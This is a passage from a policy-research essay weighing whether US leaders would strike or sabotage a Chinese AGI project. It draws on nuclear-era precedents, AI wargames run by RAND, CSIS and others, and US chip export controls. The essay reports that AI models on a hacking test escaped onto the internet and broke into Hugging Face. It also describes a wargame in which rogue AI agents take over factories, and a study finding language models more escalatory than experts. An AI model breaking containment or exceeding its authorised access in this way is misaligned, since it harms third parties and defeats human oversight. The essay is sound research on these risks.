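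The main dispute was over how fast to build American missiles. The Air Force wanted a costly crash program, which Eisenhower thought unnecessary. Gen. Nathan Twining, an Air Force officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Eisenhower, according to an official Joint Chiefs history. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, continued a large buildup as president after learning that the United States was ahead.

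The best-known plan for a first strike came after that discovery. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen, a civilian on the White House staff, outlined a surprise attack on the small Soviet long-range force. The plan was an option in case war over Berlin seemed unavoidable, not a proposal to stop the Soviets from building missiles, and Kennedy never used it. The attack looked feasible because the Soviet force was weak, whereas the exaggerated estimates of that force had mainly been used to argue for spending.

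### China's first bomb, 1961 to 1964

China's nuclear program is the closest precedent for a Chinese AI breakthrough, because President Kennedy wanted to stop it and his staff studied how. According to one adviser, Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s." William Foster, the head of the government's arms control agency, remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials spent many months planning, with Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, at the center. Bundy later described these discussions as mere talk.

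Civilians applied most of the pressure. In February 1963 Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs how to persuade or force China to sign a nuclear test ban treaty. The chiefs replied in April with a long list of options, from trade and food aid to sabotage, a naval blockade, air attacks and a nuclear strike on a Chinese target. LeMay, the acting chairman, wrote in the covering memo that it was "unrealistic to use overt military force." He warned that China might not keep its promise even if it gave in and signed, and that an American attack could bring retaliation and escalation. He thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender.

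In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

Planning continued without the Soviets. By December the chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. They had advised against using force but planned on a large scale once asked, which is consistent with Feaver and Gelpi's survey of officers. The CIA also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief and the son of its president. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down, because he wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed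 1961 invasion of Cuba.

Until then, nobody on the civilian side had analyzed in detail whether an attack was worthwhile. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, first studied what China would do with a bomb. In an October 1963 paper, he concluded that China would be very unlikely to use it first unless its own territory was seriously attacked, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive, he judged that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent. He expected the main effects to be political, as China's neighbors became more willing to accommodate it.

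Other analysts worried more. Jaeger and Weiner (1963) warned in *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability* that a Chinese bomb could put political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a conflict. George Rathjens of the arms control agency later argued that Johnson had underestimated the danger. He wrote that losing two or three of its largest cities would devastate the United States far more than a similar loss would China.

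In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. He saw real benefits, since destroying the Chinese program would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from following. His case against an attack had four main parts:

- US intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defenses.
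- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- Other countries would see an unprovoked attack as a reckless refusal to accept China as a major power.

Johnson concluded that the threat did not justify such risks. He considered a covert raid the most politically feasible method if the United States did act, and preferred to save it for a response to open Chinese aggression. Bundy complained that a related paper based on Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much."

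On September 15, 1964, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, accepted his top advisers' recommendation to let China test a nuclear weapon rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." They would consider attacking China's nuclear sites only if the two countries were already fighting. They also wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Burr and Richelson think that Johnson mainly wanted to avoid war with China and that the coming election made restraint more attractive.

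China tested its bomb on October 16, a day after CIA scientists had predicted a test within six to eight months. American analysts had assumed the bomb would use plutonium, and had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. It used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. A raid on Baotou alone would have damaged a plant that supplied material for enrichment but left the Lanzhou enrichment plant standing.

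China did not use the protection of its new weapon to attack its neighbors, as Kennedy had feared it would. Washington relied on deterrence, intelligence and export controls. Contrary to Sagan's theory, the White House was keener on an attack than the Joint Chiefs. Foreign policy experts at the State Department made the best argument against attacking, so a president facing a similar choice over AI would miss important advice by consulting only specialists in the threat.

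### The strike on Iran, June 2025

Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. US intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, but President Trump rejected that judgment. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13 and pressed the United States to join. On June 22, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at a third site.

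American politicians had been endorsing this option for years. Military Strategy Magazine notes that Hillary Clinton once promised that as president she would use force if Iran tried to build a nuclear weapon, and that other political leaders said little in response. The officers' private advice in 2025 is known mainly from press accounts, because the records remain secret. The case is therefore much better evidence of what a president was willing to order than of whether the defense establishment pushed him into it.

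Trump said the strike had "obliterated" the sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly found that it had set the program back by only a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and nobody was killed. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger air war against Iran. One night of bombing had not settled the dispute, but the later war doesn't prove that the first strike failed, because the war had other aims too, including destroying Iran's missiles.

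The Department of War praised the raid in its 2026 strategy. The raid's success could also affect later decisions by making officials more confident about the next strike, even against a very different target.

### How far the pattern holds

In these cases officials studied preventive attack far more often than presidents ordered it, and the one president who ordered it chose an opponent without nuclear weapons. Events outside the four cases mostly fit this pattern. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, American leaders considered striking deep inside China, but Eisenhower did not authorize it, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Record (2004), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, describes the "war on terrorism" as really a campaign to stop hostile states from getting weapons of mass destruction. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had no nuclear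 weapons, was part of that campaign.

Presidents have tended to avoid preventive attacks on countries that could badly hurt the United States or its allies in return, even when those countries had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it got nuclear weapons in 1949, or China before it got them in October 1964. Both could already do great harm by other means, the Soviets in Western Europe and the Chinese against Taiwan and American bases. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor but held back, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul.

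The Iraq and Iran cases also make the use of force look less exceptional than the Cold War cases do. An American president may well use force against a weaker country, and Chinese officials could reasonably worry about whether Trump or a successor would see China as one.

Four cases can't establish a general rule about how presidents behave. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that good historians embrace uncertainty and what can't be generalized, which disappoints officials looking for lessons. Iran in 2025 differed from China in 1964 in many ways. An ally had already started the war, Iranian air defenses were badly damaged, and the United States had bombers and bombs designed for such targets. We can't tell from one strike how much each difference mattered.

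The cases also aren't independent. Nitze led the 1950 review, requested options against China in 1963 and, as secretary of the Navy in 1965, joined in proposing to sink China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s. Chance also played a part in the outcomes. The United States might have bombed China if Khrushchev had said yes or if Kennedy had lived.

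### An AI program as a target

An attack on a Chinese AGI project would face some of the same problems as an attack on a nuclear program. The AI entries below are estimates, since nobody has tried such an attack.

| | China's bomb program, 1964 | Iran's nuclear program, 2025 | A Chinese AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see progress? | The buildings, but not the type of bomb or the date | Fairly well, until inspectors lost access | Large data centers, but not how capable the model is |
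| Can an attack destroy it? | Known sites, with many flights | Plants damaged, uranium missing | Buildings, but perhaps not every copy of the model |
| How fast could the owner rebuild? | Four or five years | Months to two years | Days to many months |
| Could the owner retaliate? | Against Taiwan and US bases | With missiles against US bases | With about 600 nuclear warheads |

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a narrow range of uses and relies on infrastructure that outsiders can observe. A uranium enrichment plant has few purposes, but a data center could be training AGI or running a shopping service. A nuclear test also produces unmistakable evidence. Within days of China's 1964 test, American aircraft had collected debris that showed what the bomb was made of. If a Chinese company kept a new AI model secret,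 there might be no equivalent evidence.

A data center is easier to hit than Fordow, which lies under a mountain, but the building is only part of the program. Companies regularly save copies of the unfinished model during training, and engineers can use the latest copy to resume the work on other machines. Iran may have moved its uranium before the strike, but unlike uranium, the same model can be stored in ten places at once.

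The time to rebuild would depend mostly on chips. If the Chinese company in the hypothetical case had a second data center of similar size, losing the first might delay it by days or weeks. If it had only one, it would need to take chips from other companies, buy Chinese ones or smuggle American ones, which could take many months under current export controls. Killing the engineers would slow the work further but also make escalation more likely.

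A short delay to China's program could matter more for AGI than it would have for nuclear weapons. In 1964 the United States already had thousands of warheads, so delaying China by six months would have achieved almost nothing. In a close race to AGI, six months might decide who builds it first, though how much of an advantage that would bring is disputed.

The American lead in 1964 is also the weakest part of the comparison for those who favor restraint. Robert Johnson could tell his colleagues not to panic because the United States would remain far stronger after China had its bomb. If China reached AGI first, a president might not have that reassurance. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, which would offer some of the same reassurance.

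Nuclear deterrence also protects China, and many authors consider this decisive. China had no nuclear weapons when Kennedy imagined his anonymous airplane, yet his military advisers still feared escalation. If the United States openly fired missiles at a Chinese data center today, it would be relying on a nuclear-armed government not to retaliate in kind for an attack on its homeland. Beijing might respond without nuclear weapons, perhaps by firing missiles at American bases or data centers, but Washington could not be sure where the exchange would stop.

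China's nuclear deterrent is weaker against sabotage, because sabotage is hard to trace and a threat to use nuclear weapons over damaged software might not be believable. Robert Johnson also considered a covert raid more feasible than open bombing, though he doubted that the United States could hide its role in a Taiwanese air raid. Covert action against Chinese AI has the same weakness, since a president would have to bet that it would stay secret or that China would choose to treat it as less than an act of war.

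## Crisis exercises and experiments with officials and specialists

No president has yet had to decide what to do about a rival's AI project, so researchers have asked people to respond to hypothetical crises. A few exercises feature a Chinese effort to reach AGI. Others are less relevant because they deal with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, but some of these have hundreds of players or compare several versions of the same crisis.

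### Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise comes closest to the case of a Chinese company six months from AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the exercise. The players act as the president's senior national security advisers, and someone from RAND plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion.

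The exercise has two turns. In the first, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support. The players discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, then recommend one to the president.

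Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those more worried about safety wanted an understanding with China. The aggressive response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which are slow but give skeptics time to object. In 1964, the best case against bombing China's nuclear sites came from a State Department planner who had months to write it.

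The players often wanted more capital investment and looser energy regulation for American AI companies, and they looked for ways to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data, so "aggressive" doesn't necessarily mean violent here. Those who feared China more than the technology wanted either to speed up American progress or to "counter" China's, which could mean anything from export controls to sabotage. Predd and colleagues don't mention an attack on China in their key findings, but six runs are too few to show that groups rarely recommend one. Even if 39 percent of all possible groups would recommend an attack, there would be a 5 percent chance that none of six groups did.

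The players also debated what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gives its owner a lasting advantage and whether the technical claims they were given were true. Their advice depended on the answers to both questions, which they didn't have. A real president probably wouldn't have them either and would have to rely on what the advisers already believed.

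In RAND's scenario, players learn as a fact that China's leaders have ordered a crash program with a deadline, although there is no public sign of one. Anyone who accepts this premise has already accepted much of the case for a race. Players might have given different advice if they had heard that a Chinese company had developed AGI unexpectedly, without a state plan. The program's invented budget is also less alarming than it sounds, since four American companies have announced more than three times as much AI spending for 2026 alone.

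In the second turn, if the company's claim is true, the United States has a monopoly on AGI and China is trying to end it. Burdette and Demelash of RAND consider this situation more likely to lead to war, and most American proposals neglect it. But the players seem to have spent much of their time on how the government should work with the company. Predd and colleagues don't report whether anyone wanted to use force to protect the American lead.

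### Who plays RAND's games

Two Moonshots belongs to a series called Infinite Potential. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the team ran 52 sessions of nine scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, in about a year. RAND says it has now run hundreds. Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so busy officials can take part. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. The organizers mainly want to learn what information, tools and plans players wish they had, and RAND does not treat the results as forecasts of what a president would choose.

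*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which covers another exercise in the series, gives the clearest account of the players. RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI. It then added people from national security agencies, people other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. It also invited analysts from its own staff, universities and other think tanks.

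Of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, seven were current or former senior officials and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. Everyone in one group had government experience, while another group had 11 analysts and one current or former government employee. The players in Two Moonshots may have been different, but Girven mentions experienced policymakers among them. At the series' usual ten to 16 players a session, six runs would have involved 60 to 96 people.

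This selection could bias the advice, because officials who agree to play a game about AGI probably take AGI more seriously than those who decline. A president's actual advisers would include people who had never thought about the subject and who might dismiss the intelligence report or panic at it. RAND's games are therefore better evidence of what specialists would say in the meeting than of how it would end.

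The exercises also skip an important step in real crises, when staffs at the Pentagon and elsewhere would normally turn a diagnosis into a list of options. In the game, RAND's researchers write the list. A group that never discusses sabotage may have rejected it, or may not have thought of it because it wasn't on the list. Rather than relying on votes, RAND's published method has notetakers record the discussion and analysts read the notes for the issues that decided the players' judgments. This is a sensible way to learn what people argue about, but it doesn't show how many players held each view.

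The scenario strongly affects what players worry about. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers an economic crisis, and players in nearly all of the 26 games warned that AGI could put whole categories of people out of work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions about AI and biological threats, where one proposal was better disease surveillance. RAND asked the specialists in *Two Moonshots* about a security threat, so their answers don't show that specialists would regard Chinese AI as one unprompted. Their disagreements are more informative, since everyone in the room had the same briefing.

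### When players suspect China of an attack

The scenario in Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker instead of a race. The attack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks before the system could spread. The players recognized that they could not pursue all three responses at the same time, since a government can hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it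 for close cooperation.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and begun taking over factories. Every group said that cooperation with China was vital and wanted a back channel to Beijing that had been set up before the crisis. A president who had followed the advice for responding to a Chinese attack in the first week would have alienated China just before the US needed its help.

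The confusion is easier to imagine now than when RAND wrote the scenario. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models trying to complete a hacking test had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. A victim who saw only the break-in might well have suspected a foreign government.

Players in Robot Insurgency said that uncertainty about further attacks would sway them toward more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. But uncertainty about the attacker's identity tends to slow people down. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a set of cyberattack games, including an invented crisis with Russia in which the attacker's identity was most in doubt. Across the games, the less sure players were that a government was behind an attack, the more slowly and tentatively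 they responded. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action."

These findings are compatible, and together they give reason to worry about a crisis over AGI. If intelligence reports that a Chinese company is training a new model, officials know whose model it is but not what China will be able to do with it in six months. They therefore mostly lack the doubt about who is responsible that slows people down, but have the doubt about future capabilities that makes people want to act early.

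Still, players short of time turned to defense as well as attack. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and chose to better defend military command networks and critical infrastructure, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. They also asked for ways to deter China and others from exploiting the emergency. This is evidence against the theory that security specialists favor attack because it reduces uncertainty, though it is weak evidence about officers. Several took part, but most players were civilians, and Smith and colleagues don't report the officers' advice separately.

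Once the players knew that a rogue AI was responsible, every group looked for a way to attack it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Nobody controlled this AI, so it is unclear how many of the players would have proposed such weapons against a data center in China.

### A game in which the losers can attack

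In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition in AI, players decide what their side does and face the consequences for the rest of the game, whereas RAND's players only advise. The game usually has four teams, representing technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. They compete for researchers, computing power and data as the technology improves.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI." The game's developers described growing concern about this over the years they had run it. They also found that chip supply interruptions slowed AI in the game but did not stop it, and made relations between the players less stable. If that held in reality, restricting the chip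 supply would give Washington some time but increase the risk of a confrontation.

This is the most direct evidence from any of these games that falling behind can lead people to attack. But "sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in 30. The developers also designed Intelligence Rising partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and their findings come from the impressions of those who ran it. Players arrive expecting a race, and they may attack near the end because the game will stop before they have to deal with the consequences, whereas a government that bombs a data center still has to deal with China the following year.

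Intelligence Rising also has people play each rival, so China can retaliate, offer a deal or lie. In a RAND session, the researchers write China's actions in advance, so the players can't provoke it, reassure it or find out that they have misunderstood it. This makes Intelligence Rising more useful for studying how a crisis escalates, but no more reliable as a guide to how Beijing would act. People who play Chinese leaders without having worked in the Chinese government may act out what outsiders believe about China, and an American audience could then take their performance as confirmation of those beliefs.

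### Lawmakers against an artificial Beijing

On July 21, 2026, CSIS tried to solve this problem by having an AI agent, Red Kraken, play China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, played the US government.

The game was set during a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. The PLA had in effect quarantined the island, and US intelligence saw signs that China would attack the transport networks that American forces needed. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen passwords or AI software that plans shipments. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent.

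The lawmakers spread their defenses widely in all three rounds. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. It then also attacked companies that provide software to shippers and carriers. In the last round, it attacked the AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo, which the lawmakers had left undefended. CSIS concludes that Beijing could delay an American mobilization without doing much permanent damage.

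Part of this result follows from the rules. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of the ten targets. An attacker who moves second can see this, put five on each of four targets, and win all four without being clever. Real defenders do have this problem, so the rule isn't unreasonable, but the lawmakers' losses don't show that Red Kraken understood China.

CSIS considers the game proof that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but it isn't, because nobody compared Red Kraken's moves with those of Chinese officials. The agent's training also included CSIS's publications on cyber strategy, so the lawmakers were partly playing against CSIS's existing views of China.

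The lawmakers could decide only what to defend, not whether to use force, so the exercise is evidence about deterrence by denial and not about whether Congress would support a strike. CSIS introduces the exercise by interpreting a speech Xi Jinping gave four days earlier as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. Xi had actually warned about losing control of AI, praised open-source models and offered training to developing countries. Besides testing the defenses, an exercise introduced this way may lead lawmakers to adopt CSIS's framing. CSIS also has an interest in the outcome, since it urges Congress to fund more such games and to work on them with think tanks like CSIS.

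*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) provides some evidence on whether AI can stand in for people in such games. The study compared the decisions of 214 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. There was considerable agreement on the general approach, but the experts and models differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' decisions did not differ significantly when they were told to imagine the players as pacifists rather than as aggressive sociopaths.

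A model that gives pacifists and sociopaths the same policy is a seriously flawed stand-in for Beijing, because if Chinese leaders disagreed about whether to pause a training run, the outcome might depend on who won the argument. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and today's may do better. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and they say the source of escalation by AI is still unknown.

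Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response unless its makers can provide a safety case, an argument for its reliability that outsiders can check. The failures Matlin lists include role collapse, a danger whenever a model plays someone else, and escalation caused by letting a model judge what each move achieves. CSIS made recommendations to Congress based on one session, the practice Matlin objects to. But most of those recommendations, such as secure backups and better protection against stolen passwords, would be sensible even without the game.

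### Hundreds of players and a choice of versions

A single scenario can't show what caused the players' advice, so researchers can learn more by giving different teams versions that differ in one respect and comparing the results. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did this with 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

The teams dealt with a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The crisis had four versions, which varied in whether a team learned that its own nuclear command system had a weakness hackers could exploit, and whether it had a cyber weapon that worked against the rival's system. The researchers wanted to know whether countries would strike early out of fear, hold back because they were unsure of their own weapons, or attack because they were confident.

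Fear did not lead teams that knew of a weakness in their own system to use nuclear weapons first, because they had no immediate reason to launch before they lost the ability to do so. Some of them did want to hand launch authority to lower commanders or automate it, which makes an accident more likely. Confidence was more dangerous, because teams that had a cyber weapon against the rival's nuclear command tended to trust it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

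Many writers expect AI to cause wars mainly by making governments afraid. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews these arguments, including "flash wars" between fast autonomous systems and escalation that starts when a new technology changes how governments see the balance of power. It also covers the worry that planners will rely on AI recommendations that are brittle and impossible to inspect. Schneider and colleagues' results fit this last worry better than the fear of a sudden disarming attack.

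In a crisis over AGI, a promising plan of attack might then be more dangerous for a president than a frightening briefing. Suppose the National Security Agency reports that it has malware inside the Chinese company's network and is sure the malware will ruin the training run. An adviser weighing a preventive attack would raise the estimated chance of success, which would strengthen the case for acting even though China had done nothing new. If the agency turned out to be wrong, the United States would have attacked China and gained little.

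The comparison is limited because a flaw in one's own command system may be easier to live with than a rival's permanent lead. The players also knew that the alternative to restraint was nuclear war, while sabotaging a computer program sounds much safer. The researchers call their design quasi-experimental, so the teams in the four versions may have differed in other ways. Players in a team also influence each other, so the study had far fewer than 580 independent decisions.

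Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examines declassified records of 26 war games that American officials played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against countries that had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't fully explain this, so Pauly considers other reasons, including the weapons' usefulness, the precedent their use would set, the effect on America's reputation, and ethics.

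These games had better players than almost any modern exercise, because many of them held jobs that would matter in a real crisis, or jobs close to those. They played in private, so they had less reason to impress the public, though they still had bosses and colleagues to impress. The restraint Pauly found is consistent with what Truman, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson did. But it concerned nuclear weapons, which many people put in a category of their own. Officials could refuse to use a nuclear bomb and still approve sabotage or a missile strike on a data center without seeing a contradiction.

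### Where the results agree and clash

The exercises differ so much that it is hard to add their results together.

| Exercise | Players | Who controls the rival | Finding on force or restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Six groups advising a president | RAND's script | Believers in a first-mover advantage are more aggressive |
| Robot Insurgency | 50 officials and analysts | RAND's script | Advice depends on who players think attacked |
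| Intelligence Rising | Usually four teams | Other players | Governments that fall behind sometimes attack |
| Red Kraken | Members of two House committees | An AI agent | None, because players could only defend |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 national security experts | The scenario | Language models can be more aggressive than experts |
| Schneider and colleagues | 580 players | The scenario | Trust in a cyber weapon makes teams more aggressive |
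| Pauly | American officials in 26 games | Mostly other Americans | Players avoid using nuclear weapons |

Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the cyber weapon game all suggest that people's beliefs about the situation strongly affect their advice. In each, the belief that mattered was hard to check, whether it was about how long a lead would last, who was behind an attack or how well a weapon would work. This supports the view that framing matters in a crisis, since people rely on framing when they can't check the facts. But only Schneider and colleagues deliberately changed the facts and observed the advice change.

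The sharpest disagreement is between Intelligence Rising, where players sometimes attack, and Pauly's games, where officials avoided the worst weapons available. One reason may be that a conventional strike does not break the nuclear taboo. Another may be that officials who have been through real crises know how plans go wrong. The players' goals also matter, since a team in a race game is trying to win the race, while an official in a Cold War game was mostly trying to get the country through a crisis. A president whose advisers describe AGI as a race could end up in a position more like that of the team in the race game.

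Nobody dies in these exercises, and players don't have to answer for a failed raid or risk losing an election. This could make them bolder than a president would be. It could also make them more restrained, because appearing thoughtful in front of colleagues carries no risk. Nobody knows how closely a two-hour discussion resembles a real crisis, which would involve weeks of poor sleep, leaks to the press and pressure from allies.

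Sagan's prediction that officers are more willing than civilians to start a preventive war has not been tested for AI. Researchers could test it by giving officers and civilians the same briefing and asking each group separately for its advice. In a second test, they could tell half the groups that a Chinese lead would fade within months and the other half that it would last. This would show whether belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggressive advice or is only correlated with it.

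Such tests would need many more groups than most exercises have had. Suppose 20 percent of groups recommend sabotage or an attack when a lead would fade, and 40 percent when it would last. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 80 groups for each version, or 160 in all. With ten players to a group, that is 1,600 people. RAND has already run hundreds of sessions, which would probably have been enough if it had used them on one scenario instead of many. Groups of four or five would be cheaper but somewhat less realistic.

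CNAS (2026) recommends that the government rehearse when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, so it may eventually run its own exercise. The players would be the people who might have to advise on intervention, and they could use real intelligence about Chinese networks. But an exercise limited to when and how to intervene would leave out whether to intervene. The players should also be able to negotiate, strengthen American defenses or do nothing, and someone should be assigned to argue for each.

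## What the US government has done about Chinese AI so far

Since 2022 the US government has restricted chip sales to China, ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI and opened talks with Beijing about AI. Unlike the advice people give in exercises, these decisions had real stakes, though none was made in a crisis. The White House, Congress, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments made most of them, and the Pentagon's public part in them was small.

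### Tightening and loosening the chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to send China the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS gave mainly military reasons, saying that China used advanced computing to develop weapons and to make military decisions faster. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had spoken at a conference held by SCSP, Eric Schmidt's think tank. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible." The year before, NSCAI had asked for a lead of at least two generations.

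BIS then widened the controls in October 2023 to cover more kinds of chipmaking equipment and more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of some AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The Trump administration loosened the controls for most of the following year:

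- In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allies.
- In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year its new Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. In exchange, Squire Patton Boggs (2025) report, China suspended new controls on its exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need.
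- In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now judges each application separately, and Baker McKenzie list conditions such as testing in the United States and enough supply for American buyers.

In November 2025, US officials traded away an export control for metals. They would have been unlikely to do so if they believed that AI would decide which country dominates the other.

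The loosening also made the export controls easier to avoid. Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries there without a license, according to Quartz (2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales still required a license. Greenberg Traurig (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023, so BIS was enforcing an existing rule.

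### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this exemption sharply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance," which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent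 to about 760 H200s.

Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so 760 chips might be enough to run a modest service but not to train a competitive model quickly. If several sites are networked to work as one, BIS counts their chips together, so a company could not get around the limit by renting 700 at each. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, so some of these rentals could continue until mid-February 2027.

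BIS used to justify the controls mainly by what China's military did with computing power. In the new rule, BIS says the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI, short for "super intelligence," is the administration's new term for AI in general. BIS is now openly trying to slow the training of Chinese models, whether or not the PLA would use them, which goes further than any of the Pentagon's published strategies.

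According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS doesn't mention the Pentagon, but defense officials may have pushed for the rule in private, since the secretary of defense sits on the National Security Council and the Pentagon reviews license applications along with the State and Energy Departments. The clearest public sign of a military view on chips is still Adm. Paparo's testimony about the H200, which came three months after BIS loosened the policy.

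A scandal probably affected the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier, after press reports about, among other things, his relationship with a Chinese business associate. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response. But The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* shows that officials were already working on it in August.

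The rule was popular with people in Congress who see China as an enemy. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that America's most advanced chips are not for sale to "our foremost enemy." The Pentagon used much milder language that year.

### Preparing for AGI

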